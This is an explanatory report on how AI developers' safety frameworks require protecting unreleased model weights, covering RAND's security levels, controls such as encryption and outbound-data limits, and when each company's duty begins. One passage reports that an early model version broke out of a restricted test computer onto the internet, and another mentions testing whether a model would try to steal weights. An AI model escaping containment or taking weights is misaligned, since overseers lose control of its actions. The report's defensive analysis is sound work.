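# Securing the weights of unreleased AI models under developers' safety frameworks

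## What are model weights, and what happens to a model before release?

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable models keep the weights of those models secret. They have published policies, usually called safety frameworks, on the severe risks such models may pose, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. Most of these frameworks require the company to protect the weights from theft once a model becomes dangerous enough. This requirement usually applies even before anyone outside the company can use the model.

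A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of differing strength. Each weight is the strength of one connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how training sets these strengths. The model works through a very large number of examples, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the connections so that it does better. The weights store the abilities the model has at the end of this process.

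Most of the money spent on a model goes into producing its weights. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Reproducing such a model would require the data, chips and engineering knowledge that went into it. Someone who already has the weights needs only the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which the structure of the weights may itself reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND estimated the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words.

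### Holding a copy and using an interface

Most users never have access to the weights. They type into an app, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the model runs on servers the developer controls. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, limit request rates, close accounts, update filters or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI systems, lists these controls and adds that the developer loses all of them over any copy that someone else has downloaded.

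How easily someone with a copy of the weights can remove a model's safeguards depends on whether the safeguards are in the weights. Filters that screen questions and answers are separate programs, which the holder can choose not to run. Training puts the model's habit of refusing harmful requests into the weights, so a copy keeps it, but the holder can reverse it by training the model further, which is called fine-tuning. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already fine-tuned thousands of openly available text models to disable their safeguards. They believe that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can therefore only make the work laborious.

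A third approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less for a thief to unlock. This seems to last better than defences added after training, and Bengio and colleagues cite research in which it resisted harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively. But Casper and colleagues point to one attempt, on OpenAI's gpt-oss models, where filtering did not work. It is also unclear how well filtering suits a subject like hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

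Developers also cannot recall weights once others have copied them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosted itself, and outside evaluators then found the new version excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it published that model's weights later that year and, by Casper and colleagues' count, people were downloading them more than three million times a month. A hosting site can take a file down, which deters casual users, but it cannot delete the copies already on other people's machines. The same is true of unauthorised copies. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

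Theft is in some ways worse than deliberate publication. A developer that plans to publish weights can first test whether the model is suitable for release and filter its training data. If the weights are stolen instead, the developer may have relied on filters and account bans that don't restrict the thief. Bengio and colleagues add that closed models are on average more capable than open ones, and that thieves face none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that encourage companies to be careful.

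Access through an interface can allow some of what a copy of the weights allows. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through the interface, and researchers have used this to weaken safeguards without having the weights. An outsider can also collect a model's answers and train a second model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. This transfers some of the model's ability, but the developer can at least watch for it and close the account.

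### From training to release

Training begins with pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage, post-training, shapes the result into a usable assistant. Throughout training, developers periodically save versions of the weights, called checkpoints or snapshots, each of which is a working model. During this period, the training machines, the software that stores and moves the files, and the engineers who run both can access the weights.

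A single named model is therefore a collection of files, some of them more dangerous than the one customers use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, mentions a "helpful only" version without any safeguards that existed alongside the others during training. Anthropic used it to measure what the model could do if it never refused. A thief who took that version would have no safeguards to remove. Spare copies are a familiar weakness in computer security, and RAND includes additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the 38 routes an attacker might use to get weights.

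Testing overlaps with training. Anthropic ran its automated tests for chemical and biological risks on several snapshots of Mythos Preview, and it gave outside groups, including government bodies, access to the model for evaluation. Such testers need to run a model but rarely need a copy of its weights. OpenAI described the usual arrangement in an October 2023 statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. It said it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with its partner Microsoft, and that other parties used its most capable models through an API.

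Next comes internal use, when the company's own staff and systems use the model. The number of people who can run the model grows quickly at this stage, but the number who can copy its weights doesn't have to. RAND observes that most uses of weights don't require unrestricted read access, so a company can place them behind an interface that answers requests and makes the weights hard to copy. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) distinguish between employees who can query a model, those who can fine-tune it and those who can access the weights. They want developers to tell regulators, in confidence, roughly how many people are in each group.

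At this stage, both employees and AI models can have access to a model's weights. Companies use their newest models as agents that write code and run experiments, and Delaney and colleagues note that such models often have access to training infrastructure, security controls and even model weights. Anthropic keeps its models away from the weights at least some of the time. In one test, an early version of Mythos Preview broke out of a restricted computer and onto the internet. Anthropic explained afterwards that the weights were on a separate system with significant additional security, and that the model had not shown it could enter that system.

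A model can remain at this stage for weeks, as Mythos Preview did. Results during training suggested that it would be very capable, and Anthropic, for the first time, withheld a model from general use by its own staff for a 24-hour review. Only a small testing group had access while employees ran about a dozen sets of checks, including one for whether the model would try to steal weights. Research leaders reviewed the findings and lifted the block, and the first version became available inside the company on 24 February 2026. Some outside pilot users also received early versions. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began.

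Even then, the company did not release the model to the general public. It offered access to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, and restricted them to using the model for cybersecurity work. The company said it did this largely because of the model's hacking ability, and that its framework had not required it.

Other models have followed different schedules. According to Delaney and colleagues, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. The only public figure for GPT-5 is the three weeks of access that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had. OpenAI's own staff may well have had it for longer. Some models may never be released, so a protection that starts at release would never cover them.

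A developer can release a model by publishing its weights or by offering access through an interface. Once the weights are published, anyone can get a copy and there is nothing left to guard. The leading companies offer their strongest models through an interface, so millions of people may use a model without receiving its weights. A thief could steal the same weights before or after this kind of release, though theft may be somewhat easier afterward. A public service has to be online at all times, which makes the machines that hold the weights harder to isolate. Delaney and colleagues judge that stealing a model in internal use is probably no easier than stealing a public one, and possibly harder.

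### Thresholds and protections

Frameworks tie protections to what a model can do. Anthropic (2026), looking back on the framework it first published in September 2023, describes this principle as conditional, or if-then, commitments. If a model passes a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold, the company must put stricter protections in place. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. This design lets a company commit in advance to measures against dangers that do not exist yet, without applying them to harmless models.

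Developers test models for dangerous abilities, but it has been hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. More powerful models appeared before longer laboratory studies had finished. Anthropic therefore applied the protections as a precaution, first doing so for this threshold level in May 2025, and other developers did much the same that year. In February 2026 it also loosened its commitments about what to do when a model crosses a threshold. The third version of its framework keeps thresholds but separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

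The protections on the "then" side are of two kinds, weight security and deployment safeguards. Weight security consists of measures that stop anyone from taking a copy of the weights, such as limits on who can reach the files, controls on the machines that hold them and checks on staff. How strong it must be depends on the attacker it is meant to stop, and RAND has defined five levels on that basis, from SL1 to SL5. Deployment safeguards control how a running model is used, and include refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks then in existence. All twelve include deployment safeguards, and all except that of Naver, a South Korean company, include weight security.

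Mythos Preview had both deployment safeguards and weight security. Anthropic used real-time filters against weapons misuse, with controls on who could be exempt from them, and took security measures to reduce the risk of weight theft. It was more lenient about hacking, monitoring its partners' use without blocking suspicious requests, because the partners were few, vetted and needed the model's hacking abilities. It planned to block many such requests in any later model for general release. Developers can adjust deployment safeguards in this way to suit a model's users, but weight security has to deal with people the company never chose to give access.

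The two families also tend to start at different times. The duty to secure the weights usually applies before release, while much of the protection against misuse does not. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, requires safeguards for a model at its "High" threshold before the company deploys it, but requires security controls for such models "as they are developed". Some monitoring does take place inside companies, and Anthropic ran automated checks on its employees' sessions with Mythos Preview. Still, a model is as capable in the weeks before its announcement as on the day itself, and staff can already use it during those weeks, sometimes in versions with no safeguards.

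## How strong must the security be?

Keeping out a lone hobbyist takes far less security than keeping out a foreign intelligence service. Developers and researchers often describe the difference using the SL1 to SL5 scale from RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

### RAND's five levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including some from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted possible attackers into five classes called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). They define each class by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each security level is the protection needed against the attacker class with the same number. The levels cover a model during training, research and internal use as well as after release. The table gives RAND's definitions, as reprinted in its later report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich,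 Steratore et al., 2026).

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Rough upper limit of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million (an insider has less money and skill but already has access) |
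| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The classes differ in how often the attacks occur as well as in strength. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only their few highest-priority operations. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

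To match defences to levels, the researchers listed 38 attack routes and asked the experts how feasible each was for each class of attacker. They then generally placed a defence at the lowest level whose attackers could realistically use the attack it guards against. Eight of the routes are probably infeasible for any attacker less capable than a leading state agency, so a company preparing only for criminals could ignore them.

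Each level includes everything in the levels below it, but the kind of work changes at higher levels. SL2 mostly requires applying ordinary good practice everywhere. At SL3, a company has to assume that the attacker already has some unexpected advantage, such as an employee's login or a software flaw that nobody else knows about. State agencies may know of many such flaws, so at SL4 a company has to build its most important protections into hardware rather than rely on software.

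The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that most of the advanced state attacks they know of have never become public, so public evidence doesn't settle the matter.

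In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible". It did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Some SL5 measures did not exist yet, including specialised hardware that could run a model but could not output its weights. RAND expected companies to need help from national security agencies, and thought some of the work could take years.

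Others have since begun to turn SL5 into detailed requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) starts with the work that companies must plan years ahead, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware. The standard could make SL5 easier to reach, but its publication does not show that anyone has reached that level.

RAND itself has not revised the levels. It reissued the report in June 2024 to correct formatting, add acknowledgements and make one addition to the appendix on attack methods. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same five attacker classes to research know-how, such as a new training method, which can leak in a short conversation. Their levels for know-how supplement the levels for weights. For example, a company that thinks spies are more likely to go after its weights might aim for level 4 for its weights and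 level 2 for its know-how.

### The main controls

A company needs several controls because each blocks only some of the routes to the weights. Better protection against hacking does not make up for weak protection against bribery or burglary.

Encryption scrambles the weights so that nobody can read them without a key, even after stealing a disk or intercepting a transfer. RAND asks for basic encryption at SL1 and stronger encryption at SL2, with all the keys held in a dedicated management system. However, a chip needs the unscrambled weights to run the model, so ordinary encryption does not protect weights in use.

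Confidential computing, a newer technique, is meant to close this gap. The chip decrypts the weights only inside a sealed area, which runs only code the company has pre-approved and outputs only the model's answers. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement. In mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use on AI chips, and the available versions did not protect against physical tampering with the chip.

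At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy of the weights. These rules stop a dishonest employee, or an outsider who has stolen one employee's login, from acting alone. An attacker who controlled several employees' computers could still propose a change and approve it overnight. SL4 therefore adds a waiting period, such as 24 hours, to give other people time to see the change and block it.

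The simplest narrow interface for staff accepts text and returns the model's answer. More flexible interfaces are hard to design safely. RAND points out that even with a function that returns a single weight, an engineer could extract the whole model by calling it repeatedly.

Some researchers need to do more than send a model text and read its replies, especially those who study how it works internally, and much of their usual software reads the full weights. RAND suggests letting them run any code on a machine that releases very little data, or work on an isolated computer in a room where nobody may bring in or take out electronic devices. RAND would allow at most 100 people to use the limited-output machines, 50 to use the isolated ones and 20 to make copies of the weights. Some of its experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low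 tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

Isolation removes the connections that a remote attacker would use. At SL4, the weights are kept only on systems that are physically separate from the outside world except for a few defined connections. Simple, specialised hardware on each connection lets through only a narrow set of requests, such as requests to run the model. At SL5, any copy not serving customers stays on a completely isolated network, and no more than 50 gigabytes of data may leave that network each month by any means. However, RAND's attack routes include ways into networks that have no outside connection.

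Insider-risk programmes target employees who have been bribed, blackmailed or planted in the company, and those who act on a personal grievance. At SL3, RAND recommends background checks for all staff and extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. It also recommends teaching employees what to report. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40 percent of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. At SL4, RAND recommends that people with direct access to the weights go through a programme like the US military's Personnel Reliability Program for staff who work with nuclear weapons.

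Companies also hire red teams to attack their systems and find weaknesses. RAND calls for outside testing from SL2 upward. At SL3, the testers should be an elite team with a substantial budget. They should have access to the system's design and code, and employee logins so they can imitate an insider. At SL4, a team starts inside the secure environment that holds the weights and searches for ways to get data out.

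Red teams can show whether the other controls work. RAND wants them to test each layer of defence separately, and each layer should hold even if all the others have failed. It calls for two such layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

### A hypothetical example: how long it takes to copy a model

The remaining control is a limit on outgoing data, which makes use of the fact that weights take up a lot of space. Suppose a developer has a model with one trillion parameters (another word for weights, in this context) and stores each one as a number that takes up two bytes. The whole file is then two trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes. The time needed to copy it is its size divided by the speed of the connection:

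- At 100 megabytes a second, copying takes 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours.
- At 1 megabyte a second, copying takes 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days.

With the faster connection, a thief could copy the weights overnight, while the staff were away. With the slower one, the copying would take more than three weeks, giving the developer time to notice the unusual traffic, find out where it is going and cut it off. The limit is of little use without monitoring, because a developer that reviews its logs only once a month could miss even the slower theft.

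The thief may not need all 2 terabytes. Models still work fairly well when each weight is rounded to 4 bits (half a byte), and RAND advises developers to assume that a thief would take this smaller version. Many large models also consist of partly separate sub-networks, and RAND warns that as little as a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous abilities. The table shows how much time each shortcut would save in the hypothetical case. The last column uses a much stricter limit, RAND's example for SL4, which caps the total data leaving a system each year at 5 percent of the size of the weights.

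| What the thief copies | Size | At 100 MB a second | At 1 MB a second | At 5 percent of the full size a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, two bytes each | 2 TB | 5.6 hours | 23 days | 20 years |
| All weights, rounded to 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 1.4 hours | 5.8 days | 5 years |
| A quarter of the rounded weights | 0.125 TB | 21 minutes | 1.4 days | 15 months |

Because of these shortcuts, RAND recommends setting limits as though the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. It also says the approach may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. The limit has to apply to all connections together, or a thief could divide the file between several of them. The limit also doesn't prevent someone from physically stealing the disks.

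Strict limits also hinder legitimate work. In this example, 5 percent a year comes to about 3 kilobytes, or roughly 500 English words, a second. A small research team could manage with that, but a single system serving the public could not answer many people at once. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this control. Some considered it extremely useful and thought it would hardly affect normal use, while others thought it would be ineffective and very disruptive. In May 2025, Anthropic announced early limits on the traffic leaving the systems that hold its weights.

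### How developers use the scale

Of the three best-known frameworks, Google DeepMind's relies most directly on RAND's levels. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, recommends a security level for each of the company's main capability thresholds.

For models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation, Google recommends its own "Security Level 2+". This level consists of SL2 plus measures against insiders and against well-resourced outsiders who do not work for a state. The added measures may include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks and red teams that imitate advanced hacking groups. RAND addresses these attackers at SL3, but Google's level does not include everything in SL3.

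Google gives a different reason for choosing 2+ in each area. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it argues that the people a model would help most have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be as good at stealing weights as RAND's OC3 groups. This assumes that the people who steal the weights would also be the ones making the weapons. A more capable group could steal the weights and publish or sell them, and Google accepts that a leak of such weights could be highly damaging.

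For cyberattacks, Google acknowledges that well-resourced states might want the model. It expects automated defences and changes in society to reduce the harm after a theft, and concludes that higher security would probably hold back innovation too much to be justified. It reasons similarly about manipulation, where harm develops more slowly and society has ways to defend itself.

Strong security hinders innovation largely by slowing research. At SL4, RAND recommends that a company isolate its weights, restrict the devices people bring to work and employ a security team of about 100. The team could veto product decisions that weakened security, even commercially important ones. These measures would be serious burdens for a company competing to build the best model, although RAND's experts disagreed about how large the burdens would be.

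Google accepts more of these drawbacks for models that can do AI research. It recommends SL3 once a model has been used to accelerate AI development well beyond its historical pace. Someone who stole such a model could use it to build even more powerful ones, which might make it harder for society to adapt to AI and govern it. Google stops at SL3 because it expects the acceleration to come from models built into a company's wider systems and ways of working, so the weights alone would be worth less to a thief.

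Google recommends SL4 when a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that is improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost as the team. Someone who stole such a model and had enough computing power might quickly reach AI capabilities far beyond those in Google's other thresholds. Google says this could be catastrophic if there were no effective defence, and that exceptional security is justified even if it greatly hinders innovation. Google does not recommend SL5 for any of its current thresholds.

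Google keeps wide discretion to depart from all these levels. It describes them as the minimum the whole industry should apply, and says they will achieve little unless other developers apply them too. It may accept weaker security if similar models are already public with less protection, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. It also says its actual security may often exceed the recommended level.

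Google also adopts RAND's goals but chooses its own measures. When it recommends SL3, it means security strong enough to withstand the attackers RAND had in mind. This is consistent with RAND's advice, since RAND offered its lists of measures as guidance, not as a compliance standard. Fixed lists would also go out of date. But two companies could both claim SL3 while using quite different protections, and outsiders would have no agreed checklist for comparing them.

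Anthropic has defined its standard by naming the attackers it covers. Its framework groups protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and the company first put the ASL-3 Security Standard into effect in May 2025. In 2023 Anthropic described ASL-3 as security hardened against non-state attackers, with some defence against states. The second version of its framework, from October 2024, specified criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, the company's own employees (a category Anthropic narrowed in 2025) and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.

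That version excluded state programmes aimed specifically at Anthropic and roughly ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state. Anthropic reasoned that its tests should confirm that the model would add little to what these attackers could already do. This made ASL-3 close to RAND's SL3. Anthropic also required evidence that the security worked, including independent audits and tests by expert red teams.

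OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the same security standard for all three of its "High" capability thresholds, which concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. The standard covers "external and internal adversaries", but OpenAI does not name a RAND level or specify how capable those adversaries might be. The required practices include several layers of defence, strict limits on access, approval by more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure, round-the-clock monitoring, red teaming and independent audits.

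Most of these practices also appear in RAND's lists, but at different levels. RAND introduces round-the-clock cover at SL2 and approval by more than one person at SL3. OpenAI also says its practices align with FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. RAND includes the strictest version of FedRAMP at SL4, but OpenAI does not say which version it means. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, argues that nobody can work out a security level from principles this general. The criticism seems fair, because a reader can see what sort of work OpenAI intends to do but not whether that work is likely to stop a criminal gang with a million dollars.

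OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is more specific about unreleased weights. It lists encryption in storage and in transit, approval by several people, limits on the rate of access, and screening of employees and contractors. Models run in restricted environments that block most outgoing connections by default. These are recognisably the controls RAND recommends, but OpenAI still doesn't say how strong an attacker they should withstand.

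OpenAI also has a higher threshold, called "Critical", for models that could create entirely new kinds of severe threat. In 2025 it had not yet written a security standard for such models, and it promised to halt further development of any model that reached the threshold until it had written one. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that its unreleased system Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that it was rewriting the framework.

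## When does the duty to secure weights begin?

In the frameworks of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the duty to secure a dangerous model's weights can begin well before release, but rarely on the first day of training. The company first has to find, or at least suspect, that a model has reached a capability threshold, and it largely decides when to test. Anthropic had the strictest rule of the three until February 2026, when it gave up much of that rule.

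### What the clauses require before release

Google sets two conditions for accepting the risk of further developing or deploying a model that reaches one of its misuse thresholds, which cover weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Deployment safeguards must have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and the weights must have adequate security. Google requires the safeguards "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". The security condition has no such limit, so the weights must be secure while staff train or use the model, even if the safeguards are unfinished.

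Google's rule for models that can do AI research is similar, except that the safeguards condition also covers high-risk internal use. That condition still doesn't cover further development, while the security condition again applies throughout. Google explains that different kinds of deployment are dangerous in the two cases, but protecting the weights generally helps in both.

The April 2026 version also introduced lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another models that can get around basic oversight. Google recommends no particular security level for either. It only has to judge that its security is adequate, and its existing measures may be enough.

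OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is harder to interpret. In the introduction, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. It mentions protections during development only for the "Critical" threshold, where they apply "irrespective of deployment plans". On its own, the introduction implies that OpenAI has no duty to protect a High model before release.

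The full text of OpenAI's framework shows that the duty to secure a High model's weights begins before release. The clause that METR quotes, which requires security controls for High models "as they are developed", comes from OpenAI's definition of the threshold. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's list of requirements makes misuse safeguards due before external deployment but sets no stage for security controls. For AI that speeds up AI research, security controls are the only protection required at High. If they were due only at release, OpenAI could use such a model on its own research for months without having to protect it. The critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reads the list the same way.

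OpenAI's High security controls apply before release, even though the introduction to its security appendix calls them essential to addressing the risks of deploying High models. The appendix then requires the practices for all "High capability models", without mentioning release, and the specific clause about development should count for more than an introductory sentence.

This text dates from April 2025, and OpenAI has been preparing changes to it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said it would develop the framework further to bring together its protections across training and deployment. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, describes another framework, still in preparation, that would require structured safety documentation before any major reinforcement learning run (training by trial and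 reward) could continue. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, groups the company's protections under research, internal deployment and external deployment. The 2025 clauses remain OpenAI's fullest account of when the security duty starts.

OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet legal requirements, lists protections for unreleased weights without tying them to a capability threshold. Taken alone, the list would apply as soon as a covered model had weights to protect. However, OpenAI says elsewhere in the document that its processes for assessing and reducing risk apply to models it has deployed externally, and in some cases internally. It is unclear how much this limits the security section, or what it means for a model still in training.

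Anthropic used to have a simpler test. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the duty depended on whether the company had the model, so storage alone was enough to bring the duty into effect. Anthropic could "deploy or store" a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds. If the model had passed a threshold, Anthropic first had to put the required protections in place and confirm that the model was not close to the next one.

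Under a footnote in the same version, Anthropic could continue training once it had met its ASL-3 Security Standard, even if its deployment safeguards did not yet meet ASL-3. Models below the thresholds still needed ASL-2 security, which should stop most opportunistic attackers. Anthropic therefore had to provide some protection from the beginning, and the threshold determined when it had to strengthen that protection.

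### What happens if the security is not ready

A model may reach a threshold before the company has finished building the security the model needs. Under the 2025 version of its framework, Anthropic could then use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network with no other purpose. If it could not find adequate measures, it would delete the weights, but it expected that this would rarely be necessary.

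Anthropic also promised not to train other models of equal or greater ability in the meantime. It would compare each model in pre-training with the one that needed ASL-3 security. If the new model was at least as capable, Anthropic would pause training until it had put the security in place and established that the standard was sufficient for the new model.

Google and OpenAI give much less detail. If a model does not meet Google's security condition, its risk is not acceptable for further development, which implies that development should stop. But Google does not describe a pause or explain what it would do with the weights it already has. OpenAI promises to halt development of a Critical model until it has written suitable standards, but it sets no comparable consequence for a High model with inadequate security during development. Such a lapse would breach OpenAI's framework, and the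 company's leaders would have to decide how to respond.

### What still binds Anthropic

Anthropic's strict rule had been part of its approach from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, recounts that the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic rewrote the framework in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has no rule about storing models and omits the earlier promises to delete weights and to pause training when security falls behind.

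Anthropic now lists its own plans beside more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. It argues that the risk to society depends on what every leading developer does. If one developer paused to build protections while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic said that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

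This argument is weaker for weight security than for some other protections, because Anthropic can make its own weights harder to steal whatever its rivals do. But the benefit to society depends partly on the rest of the industry, since a thief who can take an equally capable model from a less secure company has little need of Anthropic's. The argument is weakest when Anthropic has the most capable model, and the company still makes a stronger promise for that situation.

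The firmest security promise in version 3.4 concerns models at the threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it may change the details of its ASL-3 protections, which include security controls, but will keep them at least as strong. Its own plan for this threshold goes further than its recommendation to the industry, which covers only precautions against opportunistic theft.

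At higher thresholds, Anthropic plans less security for itself than it recommends for the industry. One such threshold covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic recommends that the industry have security roughly equal to SL4, depending on the attackers. Its own commitment is to protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses.

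The gap is larger for models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. In 2025, Anthropic said the highest threshold in this area required at least ASL-4 security, which would protect against theft by states. It now recommends roughly SL4 for the industry but does not promise to reach that level itself. It plans to complete ambitious security research projects, collect records of all critical AI development work, and have AI analyse those records for threats. These measures could help prevent theft, but Anthropic can carry them out without reaching any particular level of security.

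Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay. Both apply to "highly capable" models, those that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its industry recommendations, and will delay development and deployment until it has one or no longer believes that it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic instead has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument. It will then match or exceed their protections, again delaying if necessary. Neither promise applies in a close race if even one relevant competitor cannot make the argument. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it has not committed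 to pausing.

The remaining obligations mostly concern disclosure. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its protections, including security, and how well they work. It must then keep to that description or report noteworthy changes. It must also publish a roadmap of security goals, which it says are not hard commitments. Outsiders may therefore learn that Anthropic has missed a security goal, but missing one does not oblige it to stop training.

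### Four other companies

Meta (*Frontier AI Framework*), Microsoft (*Frontier Governance Framework*), Amazon (*Frontier Model Safety Framework*) and xAI (*Risk Management Framework*) also published frameworks in 2025. The table describes those 2025 versions. Companies often revise such documents, so later versions may differ.

| Company | Trigger | Stage | Security required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | "High" or "Critical" risk, meaning that the model would significantly help with a catastrophic attack or uniquely enable one | Before release. Meta does not release a High model and stops developing a Critical one | Access for a small group only, with protection against hacking and exfiltration |
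| Microsoft | High or critical risk in weapons, cyberattacks or autonomy | During development and deployment, with the first tests in pre-training | At high risk, protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders. At critical risk, a stricter standard that needs further work |
| Amazon | Tests show that the model has reached a critical capability threshold | Tests take place during training and before deployment, but the firm promise is not to deploy without safeguards | Measures against unauthorised access to the weights, with no stated strength of attacker |
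| xAI | No capability threshold for weight security | Not tied to release | Enough to prevent theft by a motivated attacker who does not work for a state |

Meta's duty most clearly applies before release, because the same finding that triggers it also prevents release. Amazon's wording leaves more doubt about whether the duty covers a model that has reached a threshold but has no launch date. xAI doesn't have to decide when a threshold has been reached, but its security standard doesn't rise as models become more dangerous.

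### Capability, detection and declaration

A duty to secure a model's weights could start when the model gains a dangerous capability, when tests detect it, or when the company declares that the model has crossed a threshold. A model can have the capability for some time before anyone tests for it, and the company may then need more time to decide what the results mean. The danger starts as soon as the capability exists, because someone who steals the weights gets the capability whether or not the company has measured it.

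A company cannot respond to an ability it doesn't know about, but it can treat uncertainty as a reason to act. Anthropic's 2025 framework required the company to show that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. If it could not, it would act as though the model had crossed that threshold.

Anthropic tested its models at intervals. A model needed a full assessment once it had four times the "effective compute" of the last model assessed, or after six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. The testing and decision were supposed to take about a month. In the worst case, a model that gained a dangerous ability just after one assessment might go about seven months before Anthropic reached its next decision. Anthropic tried to cover this period by forecasting how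 much the results would improve before the next round. It also left a margin in case someone stole the model and improved it.

Google's duty starts when an assessment indicates that a model has reached a threshold. Google says it manages risk throughout development and examines checkpoints "as appropriate", but it commits to a full assessment only before a new model's first external deployment. Suppose a model already has a dangerous ability when it finishes training in March, staff begin using it in April, and Google fully assesses it in June for a July release. The formal duty to strengthen the model's security might not start until June.

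Google uses alert thresholds to narrow this gap. An alert threshold is a warning level that a model is meant to reach before the capability threshold. It is based on test results, expert judgement and other information. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the capability threshold and prepares a response, which will usually include security measures. Google can test more often or adjust the alert threshold if AI is improving faster than expected. If it concludes that the model is still far from the capability threshold and the risk is acceptable, it may revise the alert threshold instead.

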